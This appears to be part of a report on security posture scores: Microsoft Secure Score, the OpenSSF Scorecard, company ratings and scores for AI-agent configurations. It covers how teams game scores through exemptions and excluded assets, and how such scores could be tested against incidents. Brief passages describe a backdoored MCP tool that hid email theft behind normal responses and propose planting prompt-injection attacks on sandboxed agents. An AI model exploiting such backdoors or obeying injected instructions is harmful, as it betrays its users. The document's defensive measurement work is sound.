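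Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how often tools change while their versions stay pinned. They sent the same test requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version pins stayed the same, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. Changed dependencies would explain those three changes, and a different response is not necessarily dangerous. Still, a configuration scan could not detect the changes in these seven tools, about one in eight of those tested.

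Chen and colleagues' method stores a tool's responses when a team first approves it and compares them with later ones. They acknowledge that it can't detect theft that leaves the responses unchanged, so it would have missed `postmark-mcp`, whose tool still reported sending the email successfully. Comparing tool descriptions would have missed it for the same reason. Catching such a backdoor requires comparing the package's code between versions or checking where its messages go.

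### Declared, honoured and used

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between what a file declares, how the client interprets it and whether a deployment uses it. The `find` mistake came from treating what the file declares as proof of how the client interprets it. According to Anthropic's documentation, several other Claude Code settings mean less than they appear to.

| Setting in a project file | What it appears to do | What Claude Code does |
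|---|---|---|
| Allow `Bash(find *)` | Lets the agent run any command through `find` | Still asks, in manual mode, before `find` runs, deletes or writes anything |
| Allow `mcp__*` | Approves every tool on every MCP server | Ignores the rule |
| Deny `Write(secrets/**)` | Stops the agent from writing to a folder | Never applies the rule, which has to name `Edit` instead |
| Mode `bypassPermissions` | Turns off permission prompts | Ignores it in project files since version 2.1.257 |

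A scanner that reads only the text would make three of these setups look more dangerous than they are. The third row is worse, because a scanner that gives credit for deny rules would count a protection that doesn't exist. In the last row, the risk from an existing project file fell when Claude Code changed how it handles that mode, although neither the file nor the scanner had changed. A tracked score therefore needs to be recorded with both the client's version and the scanner's.

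Documentation can answer many questions about how a client interprets a setting, but the result also depends on settings from other sources. For example, a company-wide deny rule can block a command that the project file allows. Finding out whether a deployment uses a setting requires evidence from the running system, such as whether anyone starts the server, which passwords the agent can reach, and whether the agent ever uses the permission.

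A configuration score measures what the files declare. It also covers part of how the client interprets those files if the scanner's makers have studied the client carefully, as Kapner's team did after finding the `find` error. The example agent's score of 72 therefore rates the text in its files under one version of the rules.

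## Microsoft Secure Score: a posture number used as a target

So far the example agent's score has changed because someone changed the agent or the scanner. It can also change because the team is trying to raise it. Once a manager asks for a score of 90 by December, the team has a reason to look for the easiest way to reach it. Office IT departments already work with a similar score, Microsoft Secure Score, which rates how an organisation has set up its accounts, devices, apps and data.

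### How an organisation earns points

Secure Score is a safety grade, so higher is better. Microsoft publishes a list of recommended actions worth up to 10 points each. Most of them earn all their points or none, but some earn points in proportion. Suppose an organisation can get 10 points for protecting its users with multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. If it has protected 50 of its 100 users, it gets

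10 × 50 / 100 = 5 points.

The dashboard shows the points earned as a percentage of the points available.

Partial credit treats all users alike. An organisation that protects 99 of 100 users gets 9.9 of 10 points, even if the hundredth can administer the whole network. Microsoft partly makes up for this with a separate 10-point action for administrators. An organisation can also earn 26 points with a single switch by turning on "security defaults", a package of preset protections that gives full points for three actions.

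If an organisation decides against an action, its score depends on the status it chooses. According to Microsoft, "Risk accepted" earns no points. "Resolved through third party" and "Resolved through alternate mitigation" earn full points, although Microsoft can't see how complete the other protection is. An administrator who admits leaving a gap open therefore gets a lower score than one who wrongly claims to have closed it. For devices, administrators can't choose a status in Secure Score and have to record an exception in a separate vulnerability tool.

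Microsoft says Secure Score represents how far an organisation uses the security controls in its Microsoft environment, and that it is not an absolute measure of how likely a breach is. Microsoft also says the recommendations don't cover every way to attack its products.

### The trend and the comparison with others

According to Microsoft's documentation, the Secure Score trend view shows which points an organisation has lost through changes to settings, users or devices, and has a separate timeline of actions marked "Risk accepted". Each organisation also sets its own ranges for a good, okay or bad score. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, reports that about 120 days of history are available, so anyone who wants a longer record has to save the data themselves.

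Organisations can compare their score with the average for others with a similar number of user licences. Microsoft anonymises the data, so a hospital can't tell whether it is being compared with other hospitals. The average also depends partly on what those organisations have claimed about third-party fixes.

### The cloud score becomes risk-based

Microsoft has a separate score for cloud systems, and its *Secure score in Defender for Cloud* now describes two versions. The classic version groups recommendations into controls with fixed weights, from 10 points for multifactor authentication to 1 for auditing and logging. The "security best practices" group is worth no points, although Microsoft calls it important. The weights are the same for every customer, regardless of what their systems hold.

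A new version, which DianaGrigore presented in *Breaking down security silos* (2025), runs from 0 to 100 and takes risk into account. It weights each asset by its importance to the organisation and by the risk of its open recommendations, with allowance for things like internet exposure and sensitive data. Take a customer database that scores 40 and a test server that scores 100. Their plain average is 70. If the database counted ten times as much as the server (an invented weight), the average would be

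(10 × 40 + 1 × 100) / 11 = 45.5.

This is an improvement, because cleaning up test servers no longer raises the total much. But the score is still an average, and it now depends on someone rating the importance of each asset correctly. Microsoft describes the two versions as completely different models, so if a chart switched from one to the other, the scores before and after the switch would not be comparable.

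Smaller changes also moved the scores in 2026. In March, Microsoft began assigning risk levels to cloud recommendations it had listed as "Not evaluated", which brought them into the calculation. Microsoft's September notice, *MC1466750* (2026), announced four new Secure Score recommendations and warned that percentages might change. If an organisation had 600 of 800 points and the four were worth 10 each, its score would fall from 75 to 71.4 per cent until it acted on them.

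Those four recommendations are tagged "AI-Readiness", but they concern protections on Windows devices, not the settings of AI agents. For agents, Microsoft's Defender portal has an inventory that lists each agent's platform, tools, MCP servers and active alerts, and Microsoft's AI dashboard sorts risks into categories such as identity, data security and misconfiguration. Neither description mentions a total for an agent. *Security Dashboard for AI* (Lowe, 2026) does mention an "AI risk scorecard", and adds that the dashboard assesses how well an organisation has implemented Microsoft's own AI security features. A company that protects its agents with another vendor's tools might therefore look less prepared than it is.

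The cloud score hardly fills the gap. Microsoft's recommendation that Azure AI agents should have clear operating instructions is in preview, and preview recommendations don't count towards either version of the score.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships that had looked stable tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this general problem its best-known wording in a 1997 article about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

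Before anyone sets a target for a posture score, careful teams tend to have high scores because they fix problems, which raises the score. After a manager sets a target, other teams get high scores too, some by fixing problems and some by changing what the score counts. A high score is then weaker evidence that a team is careful, even though the formula is the same.

Even under Goodhart's law, a target can do some good, such as getting a company to turn on multifactor authentication, whatever the company's motive. Problems start when a company can earn points with less effort than it would take to improve its security.

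### Four ways to raise the score

The simplest way to raise the score is to take the easy points first. Microsoft ranks its recommended actions by the points still available, the difficulty, the effect on users and the complexity, so the actions at the top of the list offer many points for little work. Starting there is sensible, but a team that reaches its target halfway down the list has no further incentive to do the difficult part. The ranking also doesn't consider how likely attackers are to exploit a gap.

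A team can also exempt findings. In the cloud score it can exempt a resource, such as a server, either as "mitigated" or as a "waiver", which means that it accepts the risk. Microsoft's *Review and manage recommendation exemptions* gives the effect of a waiver as neutral, because the resource drops out of the calculation. The formula for the classic score gives a different answer:

control score = maximum points × healthy resources / (healthy + unhealthy resources).

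In Microsoft's example, a control worth 6 points has 4 healthy resources out of 78, so it scores 0.31. Suppose the team exempts 70 of the 74 unhealthy ones.

| What the team does with the 70 | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 × 4 / 78 | 0.31 |
| Waives them | 6 × 4 / 8 | 3.00 |
| Marks them as mitigated | 6 × 74 / 78 | 5.69 |

Waived resources earn no points themselves, but removing them from the denominator raises the score by almost 2.7 points, or nearly 5 percentage points where all 58 points in the classic score apply. This is consistent with Microsoft's warning that deleting an exemption can lower the score. Secure Score for Microsoft 365 is stricter because an accepted risk earns no points.

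An exemption can also come to cover resources that did not exist when it was granted. Microsoft's *Exempt resources from recommendations* explains that an exemption for a whole subscription also covers resources that the organisation creates later, so someone who accepted a risk on three servers may have exempted thirty a few months later. An expiry date is optional, and the recommendations page hides exempted recommendations unless the reader changes the filter.

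The third way is to leave assets out of the inventory, which can happen unintentionally. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that features for finding and checking agents moved to a separately licensed service, Agent 365, on 1 July 2026. Microsoft also stopped discovering third-party cloud agents through its Defender for Cloud connectors and now points customers to another registry. If a company missed these changes, its count of risky agents could fall while all of them kept running.

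Finally, a team can set a rule that disables findings. Microsoft's *Disable vulnerability findings on images (risk-based)* states that disabled findings don't affect the score. Microsoft is replacing these rules with exemptions, which at least leave a record with a stated reason.

### An agent that reaches its target

The example agent starts with a score of 72 under MCP Scanner's penalties (15 points for a high finding, 5 for a medium and 1 for a low), and its manager wants 90. Restricting the shell, the most important repair, would raise the score only to 87. The table shows another route, in which each step builds on the one before.

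| Step | Reported score | Score with every finding counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 72 | 72 |
| Fix the three housekeeping problems | 75 | 75 |
| Accept the shell access as a risk | 90 | 75 |
| Leave the MCP configuration, with its unpinned package, out of the scan | 95 | 75 |
| Switch off the rule about email approval | 100 | 75 |

The agent's score reaches the target when the team accepts its shell access as a risk, which leaves that access unchanged. By the end the score is perfect, but only the housekeeping fixes have changed the agent. It can still run any command, install whatever version of the package is current, and email anyone.

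Each of the other three steps could be legitimate. Perhaps the agent runs in a sealed container, another team scans the servers, and the mail system has its own approval step. A reader who sees only the score of 100 can't tell whether the steps were justified.

### How much of this anyone has observed

Microsoft documents how points, exemptions and disabled rules work. Organisations may plausibly use these to hide real risks, but there is little public evidence of this, and most of it shows only that people care about the score.

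Practical 365 advises administrators to save a screenshot of the dashboard before they start making improvements, so that they can later use the higher score to argue for a raise or a promotion. That is a strong incentive, though the advice doesn't suggest earning points dishonestly. On a Microsoft forum, an administrator asked how to stop a false finding about missing endpoint protection "to get our score up". Cusimano (2024), answering *Why does "Endpoint Protection not installed on Azure VMs" falsely show as a finding in recommendations?*, reported that Microsoft was about to retire the recommendation, so his organisation would wait and get its points back. The increase would correct the score without anyone gaming it, but it wouldn't reflect any work by the team.

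An auditor could settle the question for one organisation by sampling the actions marked as resolved through a third party and checking whether the other product covers them.

False positives are also the best argument against banning suppressions. Signal Sentinel released *SignalSentinel.Scanner 2.5.1* after reviewing 65 skills in production use. The scanner had reported 584 findings, none of them an actual vulnerability, and given an F. A team with those skills could only have got a fair grade by suppressing findings or waiting for better rules.

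### Keeping suppressions in view

Signal Sentinel addresses this by letting teams suppress findings while also reporting the grade and score the setup would have without the suppressions. Each suppression needs a justification, an approver and an expiry date, and stays listed in every report under "Accepted Risks". The scanner warns about suppressions that have expired or no longer match any finding.

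When the example agent reaches 90, such a banner would show 75 beside it, and a manager could ask who accepted the shell access and why. The banner would help less when the agent reaches 100. It would show 85 after restoring the one suppressed finding, but the banner, as Signal Sentinel describes it, doesn't cover problems that the scan never looked for. Signal Sentinel handles some of those separately. It keeps findings about declared out-of-scope components in the report, marked "dormant", although they don't affect the grade. A scan that finds no servers and no skills is now graded "Inconclusive" instead of the A that earlier versions gave, but a scan that misses one file out of ten still gets an ordinary grade.

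Microsoft's customers can assemble something similar. The timeline of accepted risks shows whether a better score coincided with many new acceptances. For the cloud score, Microsoft offers a template that sends a notification whenever someone creates an exemption. Neither recalculates the score without the exemptions. A team that wants that figure has to calculate it themselves, and should report the number of assets scanned alongside it, because a drop in that number is often the only sign that an asset is missing.

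### Reporting without a total

Another remedy is to give organisations no total score to aim for. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does this in its Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators use for organisations that run essential services. Version 4.0, published in August 2025, has four objectives and 14 principles, which break down into about forty "contributing outcomes". An assessor judges each outcome to be achieved, not achieved or, in many cases, partially achieved. The result is a list of these judgements, and the framework has no formula for adding them up.

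A regulator can still set targets, using a profile that states which level it expects for each outcome. Because each outcome has its own target, a good result for incident response can't make up for a bad one on access control, the way it could if the results were added together.

Lakera's overview of agents is also a list. Each row shows a type of risk, its severity, its category and the number of agents affected. Lakera rates each agent from Low to Critical, but doesn't add up the risks to produce that rating. Where a platform provides too little information about an agent, the assessment shows what Lakera couldn't check.

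An example shows what such a list preserves. A hypothetical company has 100 agents, each with at most one finding of each type, and can spend the next quarter in one of two ways.

| Risk type | Agents affected now | After pinning 36 packages | After restricting 12 shells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shell (high) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Unpinned MCP package (medium) | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Unused tool (low) | 75 | 75 | 75 |
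| Mean score, MCP Scanner's penalties | 95.45 | 97.25 | 97.25 |

The mean rises by 1.8 points either way, but the rows show which problem the team fixed. A manager who had asked for no unrestricted shells by the end of the quarter could see from them whether the team had succeeded.

Goodhart's law still applies to the rows. The team could get the first row to zero by dropping twelve agents from the inventory, and an assessor under pressure can call an outcome achieved when it isn't. But the team can't meet the target for shells by pinning packages. People also tend to rebuild the total. If an organisation has achieved 30 of 40 outcomes, somebody will probably report 75 per cent, a figure that again lets success on some outcomes offset failure on others.

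### What managers lose

A profile with forty rows is hard to interpret. If six outcomes improve and two get worse, a manager can't tell from the list whether the organisation is safer. The answer is clear only when all the changes go in the same direction. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether the six matter more than the two. A formula fixes the answer in advance, in the same way for everyone, with weights that a critic can look up.

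Profiles are also harder to rank than scores. A manager can sort 100 agents by score in a second, but an agent with shell access and no secrets may be neither better nor worse than one with secrets and no shell access. The manager then needs another rule for which to review first, such as a decision tree like SSVC. Profiles are also harder to compare with those of other organisations, because an average profile can't be reported on one line the way an average score can.

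The loss is probably greatest for people who spend five minutes a month on the subject, such as board members. They can still follow one number on a chart if it counts something definite, such as the number of agents with an open high or critical finding, including accepted findings. In the table above, that count stays at 12 if the team pins packages and falls to 0 if it restricts the shells.

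## OpenSSF Scorecard: testing a security score against outcomes

Raising a security score matters only if systems with better scores come to less harm. The formula alone can't show whether they do, so testing this requires comparing scores with separately recorded events, such as vulnerabilities or breaches. Researchers have made this comparison for the OpenSSF Scorecard, which rates open-source software projects, and for commercial ratings of companies.

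### How Scorecard calculates its total

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, introduced Scorecard in November 2020, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). The tool runs 18 standard checks on a project's repository and gives each a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The checks look for dangers, such as unfixed known vulnerabilities, and for good habits, such as having a second person review code before it is added.

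The total is an average weighted by risk:

total = sum of (weight × check score) / sum of weights.

OpenSSF gives a weight of 10 to checks for critical risks, 7.5 to high, 5 to medium and 2.5 to low. With one critical, eight high, five medium and four low checks, the weights add up to 105. The critical check looks for unsafe patterns in GitHub workflows, the scripts that build and test a project automatically. A project that scores 0 on it and 10 on everything else gets an overall score of 950 / 105, or 9.0.

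Some checks let strong results offset weak ones less than the total score does. Branch-Protection, which covers the rules for changing a project's main code, awards points in tiers, and a project gets no credit for the third tier until it has met every requirement of the second.

OpenSSF's sample report gives an overall score of 7.9, but applying the published weights to its 13 scored checks gives 415 / 77.5, or 5.4. The sample may come from an older version of Scorecard.

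If Scorecard can't evaluate a check, it records −1 and leaves the check out of the average. OpenSSF's weekly scan of a million projects skips three resource-intensive checks, and a small project without workflows, releases or published packages typically loses another five. The remaining ten have weights that add up to 57.5. If their weighted average is 3.0, that is the project's total score. Older versions of Scorecard would have given the same project 5.0, because they gave full marks on three of the missing checks on the grounds that a project without workflows has no unsafe ones. The software company Sonatype counts missing results as 0 in its *Open source security practices*, which would make the total 1.9.

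OpenSSF warns that Scorecard's total score gives no information about what a project does, and that the score changes as the checks change. On the Scorecard website, OpenSSF's *Build better security habits* is more encouraging and presents the total as a sense of a project's "overall security posture".

### Higher scores, more recorded vulnerabilities

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared Scorecard results with public vulnerability records for 1,833 npm packages and 589 packages from PyPI, the Python registry. Cisco and the US National Science Foundation funded the work, and the researchers thank the Scorecard team for encouraging it.

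The researchers first built four statistical models to predict a package's number of recorded vulnerabilities from its scores on the individual checks. They left out the Vulnerabilities check because it draws on one of the databases used for the vulnerability counts. Three of the models explained between 9 and 12 per cent of the variation in the counts. The fourth, a random forest, did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package.

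Five checks were important in most of the models: Maintained, Code-Review, Branch-Protection, Security-Policy and Pinned-Dependencies. Zahan and colleagues set aside Pinned-Dependencies because Scorecard doesn't scan the files where npm and Python developers usually pin their dependencies. They recommend the other four as ways to reduce vulnerabilities, but their models don't establish that effect. A check is important in these models if it helps predict the vulnerability count, whether the count goes up or down.

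The fifth model used only the total. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected packages with higher totals to have fewer. A package with a total of 7 would be expected to have about two more vulnerabilities than one with a total of 3, and two is about as many as the average package had. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, and explained only 4 per cent of the variation.

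The study included only packages with at least one recorded vulnerability, because the researchers started from the vulnerability databases and dropped the rest of the roughly 958,000 scored packages. It therefore could not show whether good practices keep many packages out of the databases altogether.

The study counted vulnerabilities from a package's whole life, while Scorecard measured only recent practice. Some vulnerabilities may therefore have led to higher scores. For example, a project might have introduced code review because of earlier vulnerability reports.

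### Fewer flaws or fewer reports?

A vulnerability database contains only the flaws that somebody found and reported:

recorded flaws = existing flaws × share found and reported.

Suppose one project's careful maintainers find and report six of its 10 flaws, while a neglected project's maintainers report only two of its 20. Vulnerability databases would list more flaws for the first project, although it has half as many. Better security practice can therefore raise the number of listed flaws even while it makes the software safer.

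Zahan and colleagues raise this possibility and cite evidence that the gap can be very large. Researchers who applied five detection methods to the medical records system OpenMRS found 1,047 vulnerabilities, while the official list had 11. But popularity could produce the same pattern. The packages in the sample averaged 72 million downloads, and widely used software attracts more people who look for flaws, whatever its maintainers do. Popular projects may also have more developers and more code, and therefore more actual flaws.

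The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is to search every project equally hard for vulnerabilities. An audit team could draw a random sample of projects across the range of scores, including many with no recorded vulnerabilities, and spend the same number of hours on each without knowing its score. If good practice makes software safer, the auditors should find fewer flaws in high-scoring projects than in low-scoring projects of similar size. If they find just as many, good practice has at most improved how vulnerabilities are reported.

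Existing records could also help if they included when each flaw entered the code, when it was found, and whether a maintainer or an outsider found it. The entry date matters because a flaw that entered before the project adopted code review is not evidence against code review.

### The result reverses in a larger study

Two of the same researchers repeated the comparison and got a different result. In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) studied 146,951 npm repositories and found that those with higher total scores tended to have fewer vulnerabilities.

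| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 packages, all with recorded vulnerabilities | 146,951 repositories, with or without |
| Vulnerabilities counted | All ever reported for the package | Those open at the time, including in dependencies |
| Allowance for size, age and popularity | No | Yes |
| Higher total goes with | More vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |

The researchers also matched repositories scoring above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar age, size, activity, downloads and number of dependencies. Those above the median had an estimated 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities. The researchers interpret their regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point of score. In the kind of model they describe, however, it would mean that the expected count falls by about three quarters per point, so the size of the effect is unclear.

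Both results can be right because they concern different outcomes. Known flaws in a dependency are usually found by someone examining that dependency. A project that updates its dependencies promptly will have fewer known flaws in them, even if its own code contains many undiscovered flaws. The 2025 count therefore partly measures how well a project is maintained.

The 2025 result may also be partly circular, because the researchers counted open vulnerabilities with the same data that Scorecard uses for its Vulnerabilities check, and they don't mention removing that check from the total. If the check was included, repositories with fewer vulnerabilities would score higher even if no practice had any effect. The check gives 10 points to a repository with no open vulnerabilities and 0 to one with ten or more. In a repository with only the ten checks described above, that difference changes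 the total by 75 / 57.5, or 1.3 points, which is large given that 90 per cent of the repositories score 3.6 or less.

Zahan and Williams avoided this problem when they analyzed the checks separately, because they left out the Vulnerabilities check. After matching, repositories with better scores for Maintained and Branch-Protection had fewer open vulnerabilities, but those with better scores for Code-Review, one of the more heavily weighted checks, had more. The researchers suggest that review uncovers flaws. A team that saw only the total score would not learn that the result for Code-Review was the opposite of the result for the total.

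Results for repair speed were also mixed. Among the roughly 22,000 repositories with data, higher total scores were associated with faster fixes of vulnerable dependencies in the regression, but with fixes about 75 days slower in the matched comparison.

Sonatype separately modelled 12,786 Java projects and calls the checks "highly predictive of vulnerability status". Zahan and colleagues could not tell from Sonatype's report whether the company had removed checks that don't suit Java.

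### Research up to 2026

Several later studies use Scorecard to compare groups of projects, and their results show that raw vulnerability counts can mislead. *AgOSS* (2026) examined 66 repositories. The 55 farming projects had a median total score of 3.3, against 5.2 for the 11 general ones, yet they had fewer known vulnerabilities. They also had fewer dependencies. The groups didn't differ in vulnerabilities per dependency or in the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The higher-scoring projects had more vulnerabilities because they were larger.

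Changes to Scorecard complicate comparisons between studies. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) found an average score of 3.5 across 3,248 scientific software repositories and compared it with an average of 4.82 for npm from earlier data. Its results for the Vulnerabilities check were low because newer versions of Scorecard also look for flaws in dependencies. Part of the gap between the two averages may therefore come from changes to the tool. Scorecard also stopped giving full marks for missing workflows, which could have widened the gap.

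*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports missing checks more openly. It gives a median score of 2.9 for 5,937 research repositories and 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation repositories, along with the share of checks that Scorecard could not evaluate, so readers can see whether a low-scoring group has bad results or few results. It doesn't test whether lower-scoring projects suffer more attacks.

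*SourceBroken* (2025) comes closer to testing a score against real harm, though it examines SourceRank rather than Scorecard. SourceRank combines 18 measures of a software package into one number, and the paper tests whether that number can separate malicious PyPI packages from benign ones. SourceRank's best F1 score on real-world data was 14.87 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall, and reaches 100 per cent only if a method catches every malicious package without a false alarm. An attacker can also raise a package's SourceRank by listing the URL of someone else's reputable repository, which affects 5 of the 18 measures.

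### Company ratings and breaches

The evidence is more favourable for ratings of whole companies. Bitsight and its competitors rate a company's security from the outside, using signs such as open network ports and outdated software. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* claims that Bitsight's ratings predict data breaches. It gives the scale as 250 to 900, with higher ratings for better security. IHS Markit sells financial data, including measures it derived from these ratings.

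In *Risky Business* (2019), Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest modelled how several measurements taken from outside companies relate to botnet infections, in which an attacker takes remote control of a company's computers. Peer-to-peer file sharing was strongly related to infection. They note that they covered only a handful of measurements and one type of incident. Their result supports paying attention to file sharing, but it supports using a combined score only indirectly.

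Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, tested Bitsight's security rating in 2022. According to *BitSight & MMC study correlates cyber ratings and security incidents* (Willard, 2022), the broker combined Bitsight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents and insurance claims, then compared organisations that had suffered incidents with those that had not. BitSight (2022) announced that the rating and 13 separate measurements all correlated with incidents.

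Incidents are a better outcome measure than a vulnerability count, because an incident is something that happened to the organisation. Insurance claims also give companies a reason to report incidents. But both companies behind the study have a commercial interest in the result. Bitsight sells the ratings, and Marsh McLennan advises clients on cyber risk and arranges their insurance. Willard says Marsh McLennan chose the method itself, which gives some protection against a study designed to favour Bitsight.

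The headline result is also about statistical significance, which is easy to reach with 365,000 organisations. In a sample that large, a correlation of 0.005 would pass the usual test while explaining 0.0025 per cent of the variation. The real correlation may be much larger, but statistical significance doesn't establish that.

Some of the 13 measurements in Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* may detect attacks that have already succeeded. Examples are botnet infections and spam sent from a company's network. These are useful warnings to an insurer, but an agent's configuration score has no equivalent because it covers only what the agent could do.

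Marsh McLennan has published figures linking some individual protections to breach likelihood. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* reports that each 25 per cent increase in the share of computers with attack-detection software was associated with a further 10 per cent fall in breach likelihood. Phishing-resistant multifactor authentication was associated with a 9 per cent lower likelihood than other kinds. A company can act on figures like these more easily than on a rating, although these are also correlations.

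### Many firms and one firm

Suppose 10,000 firms are split by rating into two equal groups. In one year, 150 of the low-rated firms (3 per cent) and 50 of the high-rated firms (1 per cent) have a breach. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and an insurer that charged both groups the same premium would lose money on the low-rated group.

A low-rated firm still has a 97 per cent chance of getting through the year without a breach. Predicting a breach for every firm in that group would be wrong 4,850 times out of 5,000 and would miss a quarter of all breaches. The correlation between rating group and breach is only 0.07, even though the low-rated group has three times the risk of the other.

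The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if the firm raised its rating. High-rated firms may have larger security teams, which may prevent breaches in ways that an outside scan can't detect. A low-rated firm that fixed its certificates would look more like those firms to a scan, but its security team would be no larger. To find out whether such a change helps, researchers would have to track firms before and after they made it, preferably choosing at random which firms went first.

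### Agent scores have had easier tests

Judging by their makers' published accounts, none of the agent-configuration scores in the earlier sections has been compared with later incidents. AgentRiskBOM's comparison with a second formula tests only consistency.

The closest work is on skills. The SARS researchers showed that known malicious skills had higher average scores than benign ones, and other teams have measured how many malicious skills the scanners catch. Those tests show whether a tool can detect a malicious package. Most findings about a configuration, such as unrestricted shell access, concern a benign agent that an attacker might misuse. Nobody can label such an agent malicious in advance, so its score has to be tested against what later happens to it.

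### A workable test

A company with many agents, or a vendor with many customers, could run the test on live systems. It would score every configuration on one date and store the files, the findings and the scanner's exact version. Over the next year, it would use a fixed definition to record incidents, such as a secret leaving the company or an agent deleting data without authorization.

Reporting bias would return if each team reported its own incidents, because attentive teams would report more. The company can reduce this bias by placing the same decoy passwords within reach of every agent and raising an automatic alarm whenever someone uses one. It should also record how many tasks each agent performs, since a busy agent has more chances to go wrong.

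Serious incidents are rare, so the sample has to be large. If 2 per cent of agents have one in a year, a sample of 1,000 agents would include about 20 that did, which is too few to estimate a separate weight for each kind of finding. A sample of 5,000 would include about 100.

A laboratory test needs fewer agents. Researchers would run each configuration in a sandbox with the same model and tasks, plant the same malicious instructions in web pages and support tickets, and count how many attacks succeed. Every configuration would then be searched for weaknesses in the same way, unlike the software in vulnerability databases. The result depends on the attacks and model chosen, so researchers should repeat the test with other attacks and models.

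In both versions, the total should be tested against simpler predictors. The example agent, scored with MCP Scanner's penalties, shows how the total and those predictors can give different results.

| Version of the agent | Total score | Number of findings | High findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 6 | 1 |
| Everything fixed except the shell | 85 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the shell fixed | 87 | 5 | 0 |

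The two repaired versions are almost equally safe by the total. The second version is by far the safest by the number of findings, and the third is by the number of high findings. Researchers might launch 200 attacks on each version and find that 120 succeed against the original, 110 against the second and 30 against the third. The count of high findings would then have predicted the results best, and the penalties would need to change.

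With hundreds of configurations, researchers can measure how often an agent that had an incident scored worse than one that didn't. A score that ranks such pairs correctly half the time is no better than chance. Researchers should calculate the same figure for the number of findings, the number of high and critical findings, the size of the setup, and a model that uses the separate components. If the total score predicts incidents no better than the number of high and critical findings, its weights add nothing to the prediction. If the separate components predict incidents much better than the total, combining them loses useful information.

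The researchers must set the component model's weights using one set of agents and run the comparison on another, or the model will fit chance patterns in the first set. They should also publish the scores and planned comparisons before the attacks begin, so that nobody can adjust the formula after seeing the results.
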